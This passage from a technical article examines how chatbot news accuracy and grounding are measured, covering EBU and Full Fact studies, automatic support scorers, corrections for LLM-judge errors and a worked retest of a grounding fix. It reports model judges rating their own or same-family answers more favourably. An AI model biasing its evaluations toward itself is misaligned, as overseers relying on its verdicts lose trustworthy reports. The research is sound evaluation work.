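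The change of questions is a bigger problem. Coordinating so many broadcasters meant choosing the questions further ahead, so fewer of them concerned developing stories, which are harder for assistants. In the wider study, the six questions with the worst results, including how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake, produced significant issues other than sourcing 44% of the time on average. The six with the best results, such as how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup, averaged 15%. If a test used only these two kinds of question, the share of hard ones would have to fall by 48 percentage points to produce a 14-point improvement. A shift that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the gain.

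The BBC replaced paid versions of three assistants with free ones, which probably made the second-round results worse. ChatGPT used GPT-4o in both rounds, at least by name, and its accuracy did not improve. The share of Gemini's answers that were inaccurate fell from 46% to 25%. Better models may therefore explain some of the improvement, although the BBC rated only about 60 answers from each assistant in the second round.

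In the first round, 13% of quotes attributed to BBC articles were altered or invented, according to PPC Land. In the wider study, 12% of answers containing a direct quote had a significant issue with quotation. These figures don't show an improvement, because the first is a share of quotes and the second is a share of answers.

### False, badly sourced or wrongly attributed

For the wider study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the same assistants the 30 shared questions in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers. They counted an issue as significant if it materially affected the quality they were judging, as an inaccuracy that could mislead a reader would.

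| Category | What the journalists judged | Significant issues |
|---|---|---|
| Any | At least one of the categories below | 45% |
| Sourcing | Whether the sources provided supported the claims | 31% |
| Accuracy | Whether facts and direct quotes were right | 20% |
| Context | Whether a non-expert had enough information to understand the answer | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | Whether it was clear what was opinion and whose it was | 6% |
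| Editorialization | Whether the answer attributed added opinions to the broadcaster | 6% of answers that used its content |

Comparing this 45% with the BBC's earlier 51% would mix a change over time with differences between countries, languages and reviewers.

Gemini's results show why accuracy and sourcing need separate scores. Excluding quotes, 14% of its answers had significant inaccuracies, the lowest rate of the four assistants, compared with 20% for ChatGPT. Yet 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing issues, compared with 24% of ChatGPT's. Gemini gave a quarter of all answers but 57% of those with significant sourcing issues. Without it, the overall sourcing figure would fall from 31% to 18%.

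The sourcing figure covers more than unsupported claims. The EBU counted every answer without a direct link as a significant sourcing issue, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no direct link. Readers can't easily check these answers, but the claims may still be supported by evidence. About half of Gemini's answers with links also had a significant issue. Some named a broadcaster as the source but linked to a different organization.

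Accuracy also combines two kinds of failure. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide, defines it as agreement with known facts or with a cited source. Copilot said NATO had 30 members, accurately repeating a 2023 article from the Canadian broadcaster CBC, but the alliance had since grown to 32. That claim was supported but false, like the 1931 date in the first answer about Wenlow Bridge. ChatGPT made the other error when it said the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience". Its source suggested he lacked "preparation", so the answer misrepresented the source whether or not he was inexperienced.

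The toolkit lists these errors under separate headings, along with false causes and unjustified generalizations. In one generalization, ChatGPT said there were seven bird flu cases in the UK and Europe, when that was the number for the UK alone. The EBU doesn't publish a count for each heading, so if a later round found fewer inaccurate answers, readers couldn't tell which kind of error had become less common.

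Lost attribution, a common error in the newsroom document study, falls mainly under the category of opinion and fact. Copilot told the Czech broadcaster ČRo as fact that NATO membership offered the best security guarantees in modern history, but this was an opinion from an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra. In a related error, Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán's reforms, although SVT had only reported the criticism.

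The toolkit lists an over-confident tone as an "operational" problem, but there is no percentage for it because the journalists described examples instead of rating it. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that it had happened and suggested that the user was thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with about 3% in the BBC's first round, but the low refusal rate doesn't show how often they should have declined to answer.

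### Review by 271 journalists

Checking a single answer could take several hours, partly because poor sourcing made the evidence hard to find. In total, 271 journalists rated 3,062 answers, or about 11 each, including answers to the broadcasters' own questions. If each answer took two hours on average, one person working full time would need more than three years. An automatic judge can cover far more. In the study of trending Google searches, a language model checked 98,020 claims.

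Using so many reviewers made it harder to apply one standard. The EBU hid the assistants' names from the journalists and gave them written and video instructions with worked examples. Project teams then checked every significant issue the journalists had recorded. This could remove false alarms, but it couldn't find errors in answers a journalist had passed. The EBU does not report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer.

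The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the participating organizations and languages. With about 120 answers in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a range that wide. Assistants may perform worse or have fewer good sources in some languages, and some reviewers may have been stricter than others. To separate these explanations, journalists from several broadcasters could rate the same translated answers.

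The reviewers also worked for organizations with an interest in the results. Public broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their content, and the EBU used its report to call for regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favoritism between them but can't remove a general bias against chatbots. If that bias stayed the same, it would affect comparisons between rounds less than the results of any single round.

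The EBU and its members were looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The EBU says the method relies too heavily on human reviewers to run regularly at a large scale without further development.

### The same 22 questions every day

Full Fact chose a narrower test that it could repeat more often. Its first report on the benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks of daily questions to several leading chatbots in 2026. The 22 questions range from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers and data scientists scored the answers by hand on five criteria.

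- Factuality covers whether claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency includes good sources, a clear line between fact and opinion, and openness about uncertainty.
- Timeliness means giving current information and recognizing when it may be out of date.
- Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is worded differently.
- Civic responsibility includes balance on questions that matter to democracy and avoiding the spread of misinformation.

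The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old policies or figures as current. Several also presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere, the same kind of generalization ChatGPT made with its bird flu figure. The quality of their sourcing varied, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

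A chatbot can be wrong on Sunday and right on Monday even if the system hasn't changed. If it has an 80% chance of answering correctly each day, there is a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) of that sequence. Someone who tested it only on those two days would see an apparent improvement. Repeated sampling helps distinguish such luck from a lasting change.

Suppose a tester asks three chatbots for the weight limit on Wenlow Bridge every day for ten weeks. At the start of week 9, the county finishes strengthening the bridge and raises the limit from 18 to 26 tonnes.

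| Correct answers | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–8 | Weeks 9–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 11 of 14 | 34 of 42 | 11 of 14 | 56 of 70 |
| Chatbot B | 0 of 14 | 42 of 42 | 14 of 14 | 56 of 70 |
| Chatbot C | 14 of 14 | 42 of 42 | 0 of 14 | 56 of 70 |

All three score 80%. Chatbot A's errors are spread across the ten weeks, as random errors would be. Chatbot B was wrong every day for two weeks and then right every day, so something probably changed at the start of week 3. Chatbot C kept giving the old limit after the county had raised it. The daily record shows when B changed but not whether the cause was a new model, a change to its search system or a new web page.

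These scores are correct only if the tester updates the reference answer in week 9. If it stayed at 18 tonnes, the tester would mark B's last 14 correct answers wrong and B would drop to 60%, while C, the chatbot with outdated information, would rise to 100%, the highest score.

The EBU dealt with this problem by recording the date of each answer and telling journalists to judge it by the facts on that day. Pope Francis had died in April 2025, so by late May the correct answer to "Who is the Pope?" was Leo XIV. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Francis in at least one answer, and Copilot did so while giving the date of his death. SimpleQA avoids the problem by asking questions whose answers don't change, but it can't test whether a chatbot keeps up with the news.

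Full Fact's consistency criterion is also harder to apply when facts change. Taken literally, it would reward chatbot C for repeating the old limit and penalize chatbot B for updating its answer. Consistency is a useful measure only while the correct answer stays the same, and even then a chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time.

Asking a chatbot the same 22 questions once a day for 70 days gives 1,540 answers. That is enough to measure the chatbot's reliability on those questions quite precisely, but it provides little evidence of how the chatbot would handle others.

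### Before and after a fact check

An earlier Full Fact test shows how new web pages can change a chatbot's answers. From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked chatbots about claims they were about to fact-check, then asked again after publishing the fact checks. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, along with ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, but did not specify a particular model for the last two.

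In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from after. Some of these involved several chatbots, so counting each chatbot's mistake separately gives 60 before and seven after. Six of those seven repeated an earlier mistake.

The drop from 60 to seven doesn't measure how much the fact checks helped, because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked in total or how many it repeated for each chatbot. Regression to the mean would also account for some of the drop. The evidence is stronger where a chatbot cited the new article, as Grok and a Gemini model did when they correctly answered questions about a fake picture of burning ambulances and a false story about the commentator Katie Hopkins. Answers that cite new articles can improve without any change to the model.

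Chatbots didn't always answer correctly after Full Fact published an article on a claim. Two versions of Gemini continued to describe an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. Grok first invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the article appeared, Grok corrected that error but denied that Mamdani was the mayor. A test that checked only for the original mistake would have passed the second answer.

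Full Fact could measure the effect of publication more directly by asking each question several times before and after its article appears. It could also repeat questions about claims it hasn't yet covered. If those answers improved as much, the fact checks would be unlikely to explain the improvement.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used a developer connection (an API) instead of the products most people use. The objection is fair if the results are used to estimate everyday error rates. But specifying a version of Gemini through the API makes it easier to attribute a change in the results to the web. The EBU used free consumer products, which was more realistic but gave it less control.

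OpenAI also objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. One result suggests that this affected the answers. When asked about a fake picture of a political rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro described it as the back of a bus, and ChatGPT described it as a car boot sale. The models may not have received the picture, in which case their answers should have made that clear.

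Google said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". But it ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when fact checks were already online. The result doesn't show that the website would have answered correctly before the fact checks appeared.

Full Fact, the charity that runs the daily benchmark, plans more reports over the next year and has published its 22 questions with their reference answers. A chatbot with web search could now find those answers, so a higher score on the same questions might result from their publication. Adding new questions and keeping their answers private until the next round would help test for this.

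## Testing the judge: an audit of eight support scorers

Checking one chatbot answer could take the EBU's journalists several hours, so most tests of support use an automatic judge. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, compared eight automatic scorers with human labels and found that none was close to the best on every dataset. Anyone running a retest also needs to know what mistakes the judge makes, because they can make a real improvement look smaller or show an improvement that didn't happen.

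### How automatic judges decide

The simplest judges count shared words. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. The first notice about Wenlow Bridge contains the sentence "The work cost the county £4.2 million." The false claim "The work cost the county £2.4 million" shares five of seven distinct words with that sentence and scores 0.71, while the correct claim "The repairs came to £4.2 million" shares only three of nine and scores 0.33.

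An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It would represent "repairs" and "work" as close in meaning here, but it may also give high similarity to two sentences that differ only in a figure. BERTScore compares individual words, pairing each with its closest match in the other text.

Entailment models learn from labelled sentence pairs, like those Bowman and colleagues collected, to estimate how likely one text is to follow from another. This is much closer to judging whether a source supports a claim, but the training examples are mostly short, whereas a cited page can be many sentences long.

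*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a checker trained to compare model answers with documents. Older checkers often overlooked one of several facts in a sentence, or failed to combine evidence from different parts of a document. To address both problems, the developers had GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact in a claim, so that the fact followed only from both together. For the claim that a 20-tonne lorry can't use Wenlow Bridge, one sentence might say that the bridge is closed to lorries over the county's standard limit, and the other that the standard limit is 18 tonnes. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing both sentences and another that left one out and so didn't support the claim.

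The developers also made examples by deleting sentences from real documents. They trained small models on about 14,000 synthetic examples and, in most cases, 21,000 existing entailment pairs. The best model matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of ten human-labelled datasets at a 400th of the cost. It scores each claim, and a score above 0.5 normally counts as support. HallOumi++, which Oumi used on Google's overviews, is also a trained checker.

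A general language model given written instructions can also act as the judge, as in HalluHard. Ding and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a claim and its evidence and asked for a number from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). They compared Claude with the eight cheaper scorers.

### Eight scorers and four datasets

The human labels came from *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which combines seven datasets of claims and cited evidence. People had judged whether the evidence supported each claim. Li and colleagues balanced each dataset so that half its claims were supported. Ding and colleagues used 1,610 claims from four of the datasets.

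The audit measured each scorer by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

| Scorer | AttributedQA (short claims) | LFQA (long answers) | Stanford-GenSearch (search engine answers) | ExpertQA (experts' questions) |
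|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Embeddings, MiniLM | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Embeddings, MPNet | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Overlap and embeddings combined | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Entailment, general training | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Entailment, with FEVER training | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
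| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The general entailment model was the best of the eight on short claims but little better than chance on LFQA. LFQA has only 168 test claims, but the gap between this model and BERTScore is far too large to be luck (95% interval: 0.24 to 0.50).

Long answers alone don't explain the collapse. On HAGRID, another set of long answers, the same entailment model came first with 0.80. HAGRID's evidence consists of short quotations, whereas LFQA's averages 321 words, so long evidence may be the problem. Ding and colleagues do not call it the cause. Letting the model read twice as much text did not help, and its scores still varied greatly between datasets with evidence of similar length.

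BERTScore probably did well on LFQA because most of the unsupported claims there were worded very differently from their evidence. Comparing words is a poor way to detect a wrong figure or an invented motive. On VitaminC, a set of short claims that people had edited, BERTScore reached only 0.60, against 0.81 for the general entailment model. If a grounding fix makes a system copy more phrases from its sources, a score based on wording will probably rise whether or not more claims are supported.

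### Choosing a scorer by its average

A tester without human labels might pick the scorer with the best average on other people's datasets. Ding and colleagues tried this by holding out each dataset in turn and choosing the scorer with the highest average AUROC on the other three. The table shows this rule applied to their results.

| Held-out dataset | Scorer chosen | Its AUROC | Best available | Loss |
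|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| LFQA | General entailment | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

The average loss is 0.17. Using MiniCheck every time would have given an average loss of only 0.04, but that figure comes from choosing MiniCheck after seeing all the results. MiniCheck came first on four of eight further datasets, and three other scorers shared the rest. All eight datasets come from the collection that MiniCheck's developers assembled to test it. MiniCheck is a sensible default for a tester who can't check anything else, but a sample of human labels from the tester's own data is a better guide.

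Claude Opus 4.8 never fell close to chance, but it cost about 100 times more and was not the best on every dataset. It also returned no usable score for 72 of the 480 claims in its sample. Ding and colleagues couldn't tell how many were refusals and how many were technical failures. Giving all 72 a neutral score of 0.5 lowers the AUROCs slightly, to between 0.71 and 0.89. The model's result on LFQA may understate its ability, because the researchers cut the evidence off at 1,500 characters, and 321 words usually exceed that.

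Agreement between two language models is a poor substitute for human labels. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 separately labelled 160 claims. Their agreement was 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with people, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of the disagreement with people may come from the human labels. Li and colleagues examined more than 300 errors by GPT-3.5 and attributed about 27% to annotators having seen the whole web page when the model had only an excerpt. Most of the rest involved details the model overlooked or inferences it failed to make.

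### A large rewrite that left the scores flat

Many tests don't measure support. Ding and colleagues trained two small Qwen models, rewarding sentences that were supported by the supplied evidence and depended on having it. They then compared the models' answers to 948 questions before and after training.

The smaller model changed 90% of its answers, but its scores on three common measures stayed nearly the same. The share of expected short answers that appeared in its text fell from 0.299 to 0.297. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, rose from 0.219 to 0.225, and the average number of citations fell from 1.05 to 1.04. The larger model's scores also changed little.

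The test does not establish that the measures missed an improvement in grounding. Ding and colleagues call it "motivation, not proof", because they did not establish that grounding had improved. The training may have changed only the wording. None of the three measures compares a claim with its evidence, so they could not distinguish the two explanations. People would need to check the support for a sample of answers from before and after the training.

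### Rubrics for individual questions

Better instructions can bring a judge closer to human decisions. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions about audio recordings. Many of its 12,000 questions contain a false premise, such as asking which violin technique a pianist is using. A good answer might correct the mistake or say that the recording doesn't reveal any violin technique, so a single reference answer would not be enough to score responses.

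The researchers gave their judge, Qwen3.8-27B, a rubric for each question stating what would make an answer hallucinated and what would make it grounded. Another model drafted the rubrics from a text description of the recording. They compared the judge's verdicts with labels from seven annotators, then revised how the rubrics were written. In the violin example, they would broaden a rubric that demanded a correction, because the judge would otherwise wrongly fail an honest "I cannot identify a violin technique".

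Adding the judge's components one at a time showed that the rubrics produced the largest gain in agreement with people. A clearer prompt and human-labelled examples also helped, but web search made little difference. The final judge agreed with people on 90.1% of answers, about four percentage points less than people agreed with each other. Two other versions of the rubrics gave 86.4% and 89.3% agreement, so the wording of the rubrics matters too.

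The agreement rate may be lower on new answers because the researchers used the same annotated answers to both refine and test the judge. The annotators could also see the rubrics while labelling, which would tend to bring their decisions closer to the judge's.

The same approach suits unsupported inferences. If the question is why the county repaired Wenlow Bridge, a rubric could fail any answer that gives a cause and pass one that says the notice doesn't give a reason.

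### Correcting for the judge's errors

An agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge overcounts or undercounts unsupported claims. Suppose 20% of claims are unsupported and the judge agrees with people on 90% of all claims. The measured unsupported rate will be 10% if all the judge's errors are unsupported claims it marked as supported, or 30% if they are all supported claims it marked as unsupported.

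Testers therefore need two figures. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. The rate that the judge reports is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

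*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula, which dates from 1978, to judges that assess whether answers are correct. The algebra is the same for unsupported claims.

If 200 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 160 of them and 80 of the 800 supported claims, for a rate of 24%. If a fix halves the number of unsupported claims to 100, the judge flags 80 of those and 90 of the 900 supported claims, for a rate of 17%. The measured rate falls by seven points, although the true rate falls by ten. The formula recovers the true rates: (0.24 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 = 20% and (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 = 10%.

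The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is called Youden's J and equals the fraction of a real change that appears in the judge's results. On Stanford-GenSearch, Li and colleagues' results imply that GPT-4, without step-by-step reasoning, had a sensitivity of only 0.34 and a specificity of 0.93. A real ten-point fall would have appeared as a fall of less than three points. GPT-4 is now old, but its sensitivity of 0.69 on AttributedQA shows how much the same judge can vary between datasets.

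To estimate the two figures, people label a sample of claims that the judge has also scored. The sample must include claims that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. It also adds uncertainty to the result. Lee and colleagues give a standard error of approximately

√[r(1 − r) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b) ÷ m₀ + t² × a(1 − a) ÷ m₁] ÷ (a + b − 1)

Here r is the observed rate among n test claims, t is the corrected rate, a is sensitivity and b is specificity. People labelled m₀ claims as supported and m₁ as unsupported. With 1,000 test claims and 100 labelled claims of each kind, the corrected rate of 20% has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points. Even an unlimited number of test claims would reduce that only to about seven, so more human labels would help more than a larger test.

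### When a fix changes the judge's errors

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the labelled sample and the test contain different shares of unsupported claims. This is useful for a retest, because a successful fix changes that share. But the judge's sensitivity and specificity must stay the same, and a fix that also changes the style of the answers may alter them. For example, if a model starts attaching a confident citation to every sentence, its unsupported claims might become harder to detect.

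Suppose such a fix leaves the true rate at 20% but lowers the judge's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60. Of 1,000 claims, the judge now flags 120 unsupported ones and 80 supported ones, so the observed rate falls from 24% to 20%.

| | True rate | Sensitivity | Observed rate | Corrected with the old sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 20% | 0.80 | 24% | 20% |
| Fix that halves unsupported claims | 10% | 0.80 | 17% | 10% |
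| Fix that changes only the style | 20% | 0.60 | 20% | 14% |

The correction increases the false improvement from four points to nearly six. With the new sensitivity, the formula would give the right answer: (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ 0.50 = 20%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which this problem reversed a result. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened this gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

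Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++, a method that relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points. These were judgments of correctness, but the same arithmetic applies to support. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference. In a retest, people should therefore label claims from both the old and new answers.

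### Judges that favor their own family

Changing the model that writes the answers can also change the judge's errors. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight sets of answers. With the models' names hidden, each judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Showing the names slightly weakened this preference.

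A judge may also favor answers from its own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open models without letting any judge grade its own answers. Judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. Judges also tended to favor text they could predict more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The researchers don't claim that predictability caused the effect.

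Judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are strict. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check, such as whether an answer contained a comma. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if it was their own. In the bridge example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 passes 20% of unsupported claims. If it passed 30% of those written by its own model, its sensitivity for that model's claims would be 0.70. Switching to that model to write the answers would then lower the observed rate of unsupported claims from 24% to 22%, even if the true rate stayed the same.

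The size and direction of the bias vary. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five of six judges favored their own answers, but two marked down other models of their own technical type. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no preference for its own answers in that study. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, it favored its own answers on programming but was slightly harder on them on medical questions.

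An earlier test of support had the same weakness. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reported an accuracy of about 85% for GPT-4 as a judge of answers from Microsoft's New Bing, which also ran on GPT-4, and warned that this overlap could have skewed the result. Using judges from several model families helps, but in Pombal and colleagues' tests a majority vote of five judges reduced the bias without removing it.

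## A worked retest of a grounding fix

In this invented example, a haulage firm near Wenlow Bridge gives its staff an assistant that answers questions from company documents such as the drivers' handbook, the route notes and the expenses policy. Staff complain that it adds things the documents don't contain. The operator then instructs it to state only what the documents support, and wants to know whether this fixes the problem.

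Mohammadi (2026) tested a fix much like this one in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered three-part questions from notes that often covered only some of the parts. Without an instruction to stay within the notes, they made unsupported claims about 71% and 90% of the uncovered parts, respectively. With the instruction, the figures were 0% and 6%.

Thirty cases were enough to show an effect that large, but many fixes have smaller effects. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, Michaels and Johnson (2026) added two filters to a system that answers scientific questions. One removed irrelevant passages before the system wrote its answer, and the other removed citations that didn't support the answer's claims. On 47 questions, the average share of claims supported by the cited documents rose from 74.1% to 75.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

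### Decisions made before the test

The operator writes a plan before running the test. The main measure is the answer failure rate on fresh prompts. The operator will keep the instruction only if this rate falls by at least 5 percentage points, the smallest worthwhile change, and the 95% interval for the change excludes zero. To limit side effects, the plan also states that correct answers to questions that need a legitimate inference must not fall by more than 5 points. Fixing these rules in advance stops the operator from picking whichever measure improved most.

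The plan also sets the number of prompts. A prompt on which both systems pass, or both fail, doesn't show which is better. The number needed therefore depends on the share of prompts whose verdict changes, d, and the smallest change to detect, δ:

n ≈ 7.85 × d ÷ δ²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. The verdict changed on 10 of 80 pilot prompts, so d is 12.5%. Detecting a 5-point fall takes 7.85 × 0.125 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 393 prompts, which the operator rounds up to 400.

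*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to methods for answering questions about long videos. With 200 questions, its comparisons could reliably detect only differences of 8 to 10 points, while the gains reported in that field were 1 to 5 points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checked five standard formulas and programs for calculating sample size and found that three give half the required number if the user applies a common correction for pairing to their output.

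### Five groups of prompts

| Group | Prompts | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures, reported by staff | 60 | Whether the fix corrects the errors people complained about |
| Fresh prompts of the same kind | 400 | Whether it works on similar questions that nobody used to design it |
| Ordinary traffic, a random sample of a week's questions | 600 | How much difference it makes in everyday use |
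| Evidence removed from the documents | 100 | Whether the assistant invents an answer when the documents have none |
| Legitimate inference | 100 | Whether the fix makes the assistant too literal |

Someone who hasn't seen the new system's answers writes the fresh prompts to resemble the known failures. These prompts are harder than ordinary questions, so ordinary traffic needs its own group.

To make the prompts with evidence removed, the operator takes questions that the documents answer, deletes the relevant passages and searches the remaining documents for other copies of the answer. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) did this with 400 questions from each of its datasets. Its best system refused 83% of them on average and gave a wrong answer to 8%. The remaining 9% or so were correct answers given without evidence, which also count as failures for the haulage assistant because staff could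 not check them.

This group doesn't show what happens when a document is wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models the same questions with the evidence present, removed, or altered to support a wrong answer. When told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was removed but 42% when it was altered. Most of the answers based on altered evidence repeated the planted error, so the passages supported them but they were false.

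The inference group includes questions such as whether one of the firm's tankers can use Wenlow Bridge. The route notes give the 18-tonne limit and the handbook gives a tanker's weight as 26 tonnes, but no document states that tankers can't cross. *GRACE* (2026) has a useful rule for choosing such questions, which is that the passage must contain everything needed to verify the answer. This excludes questions that depend on a new fact or an unstated assumption.

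### Running and judging the answers

The two systems take turns answering, and each answers every prompt five times in the same week. Saved answers from the old system are a poor substitute because the model may have changed since then. Setting its temperature (the amount of randomness in its answers) to zero doesn't solve this. In earlier runs at that setting, Mohammadi found that one case gave the same verdicts in 9 of 10 runs on one day, then the opposite answer in all three runs six days later. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can also change the average score.

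Two people judge each system's first answer to each of the 400 fresh prompts. A colleague removes the system names and shuffles the 800 answers. The judges may still recognize the new system if it often writes "the documents do not say", so the colleague asks them to guess which system wrote a sample of the answers. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

A model judges the remaining runs and the other groups. People label a sample of its verdicts for each system, so that the operator can correct for the judge's errors on each system separately. The fix may shorten the answers, and the judge's error rate can change with their length. Valjakka and colleagues took 138 answers that people had passed and cut each one down to its core answer. The share wrongly failed by a judge told to look for support then fell by 30 percentage points.

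The judge also needs a rule for refusals. RAGAS, a common automatic checker, counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. In Mohammadi's test, it gave less than full marks to all 20 answers it scored, including five with no unsupported claims. Tang and colleagues tell their judge to skip statements that something is absent unless the document contradicts them. The operator's plan passes every refusal at this stage and counts needless ones separately.

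### Unsupported answers fall from 120 to 88

| Fresh prompts | New answer passes | New answer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer passes | 252 | 28 | 280 |
| Old answer fails | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 312 | 88 | 400 |

The failure rate falls from 30% to 22%. The new system repairs 60 failures and introduces 28, so the paired difference is (60 − 28) ÷ 400, or 8 points. With b repairs, c new failures and n prompts, its standard error is

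√[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n = √(88 − 2.56) ÷ 400 = 2.3 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 3.5 to 12.5 points.

McNemar's test asks whether the 88 changed verdicts could have split this unevenly by chance. If the instruction made no difference, a repair and a new failure would be equally likely, like heads and tails. The test statistic is

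(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = 32² ÷ 88 = 11.6

The usual threshold is 3.84. Tossing a coin 88 times would produce a split at least as uneven as 60 to 28 only about once in 1,000 attempts.

Ignoring the pairing treats the results as if the two systems had answered different sets of 400 prompts. The standard error would then be

√[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.78) ÷ 400] = 3.1 points

and the interval would be about 2 to 14 points. Pairing narrows it because both systems tend to fail on the same difficult prompts. Across 40 comparisons of open models, Kotawala found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many prompts as an unpaired one.

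The fall meets the plan's first two conditions, but the interval includes values below 5 points, so the true improvement may be smaller than the operator wanted. The verdict changed on 22% of prompts, many more than expected from the pilot. At that rate, reliably detecting a 5-point fall would have taken about 690 prompts.

Huang's review of training-free fixes recommends reporting a repair rate and a harm rate as well as the net change. Here the repair rate is 60 in 120, or 50%, and the harm rate is 28 in 280, or 10%. A fix that repaired 32 failures and introduced none would lower the failure rate by the same 8 points without harming users who had been getting good answers.

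### How much of this is luck

Some of the 28 new failures would have occurred without the fix. If two runs of the old system gave different verdicts on 12% of the prompts, comparing them would show about 24 repairs and 24 new failures.

A total can hide this variation. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11.

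Averaging several runs reduces this noise. In Miller's analysis, the standard error of a paired difference with K runs of each system is

√[(V + (L₁ + L₂) ÷ K) ÷ n]

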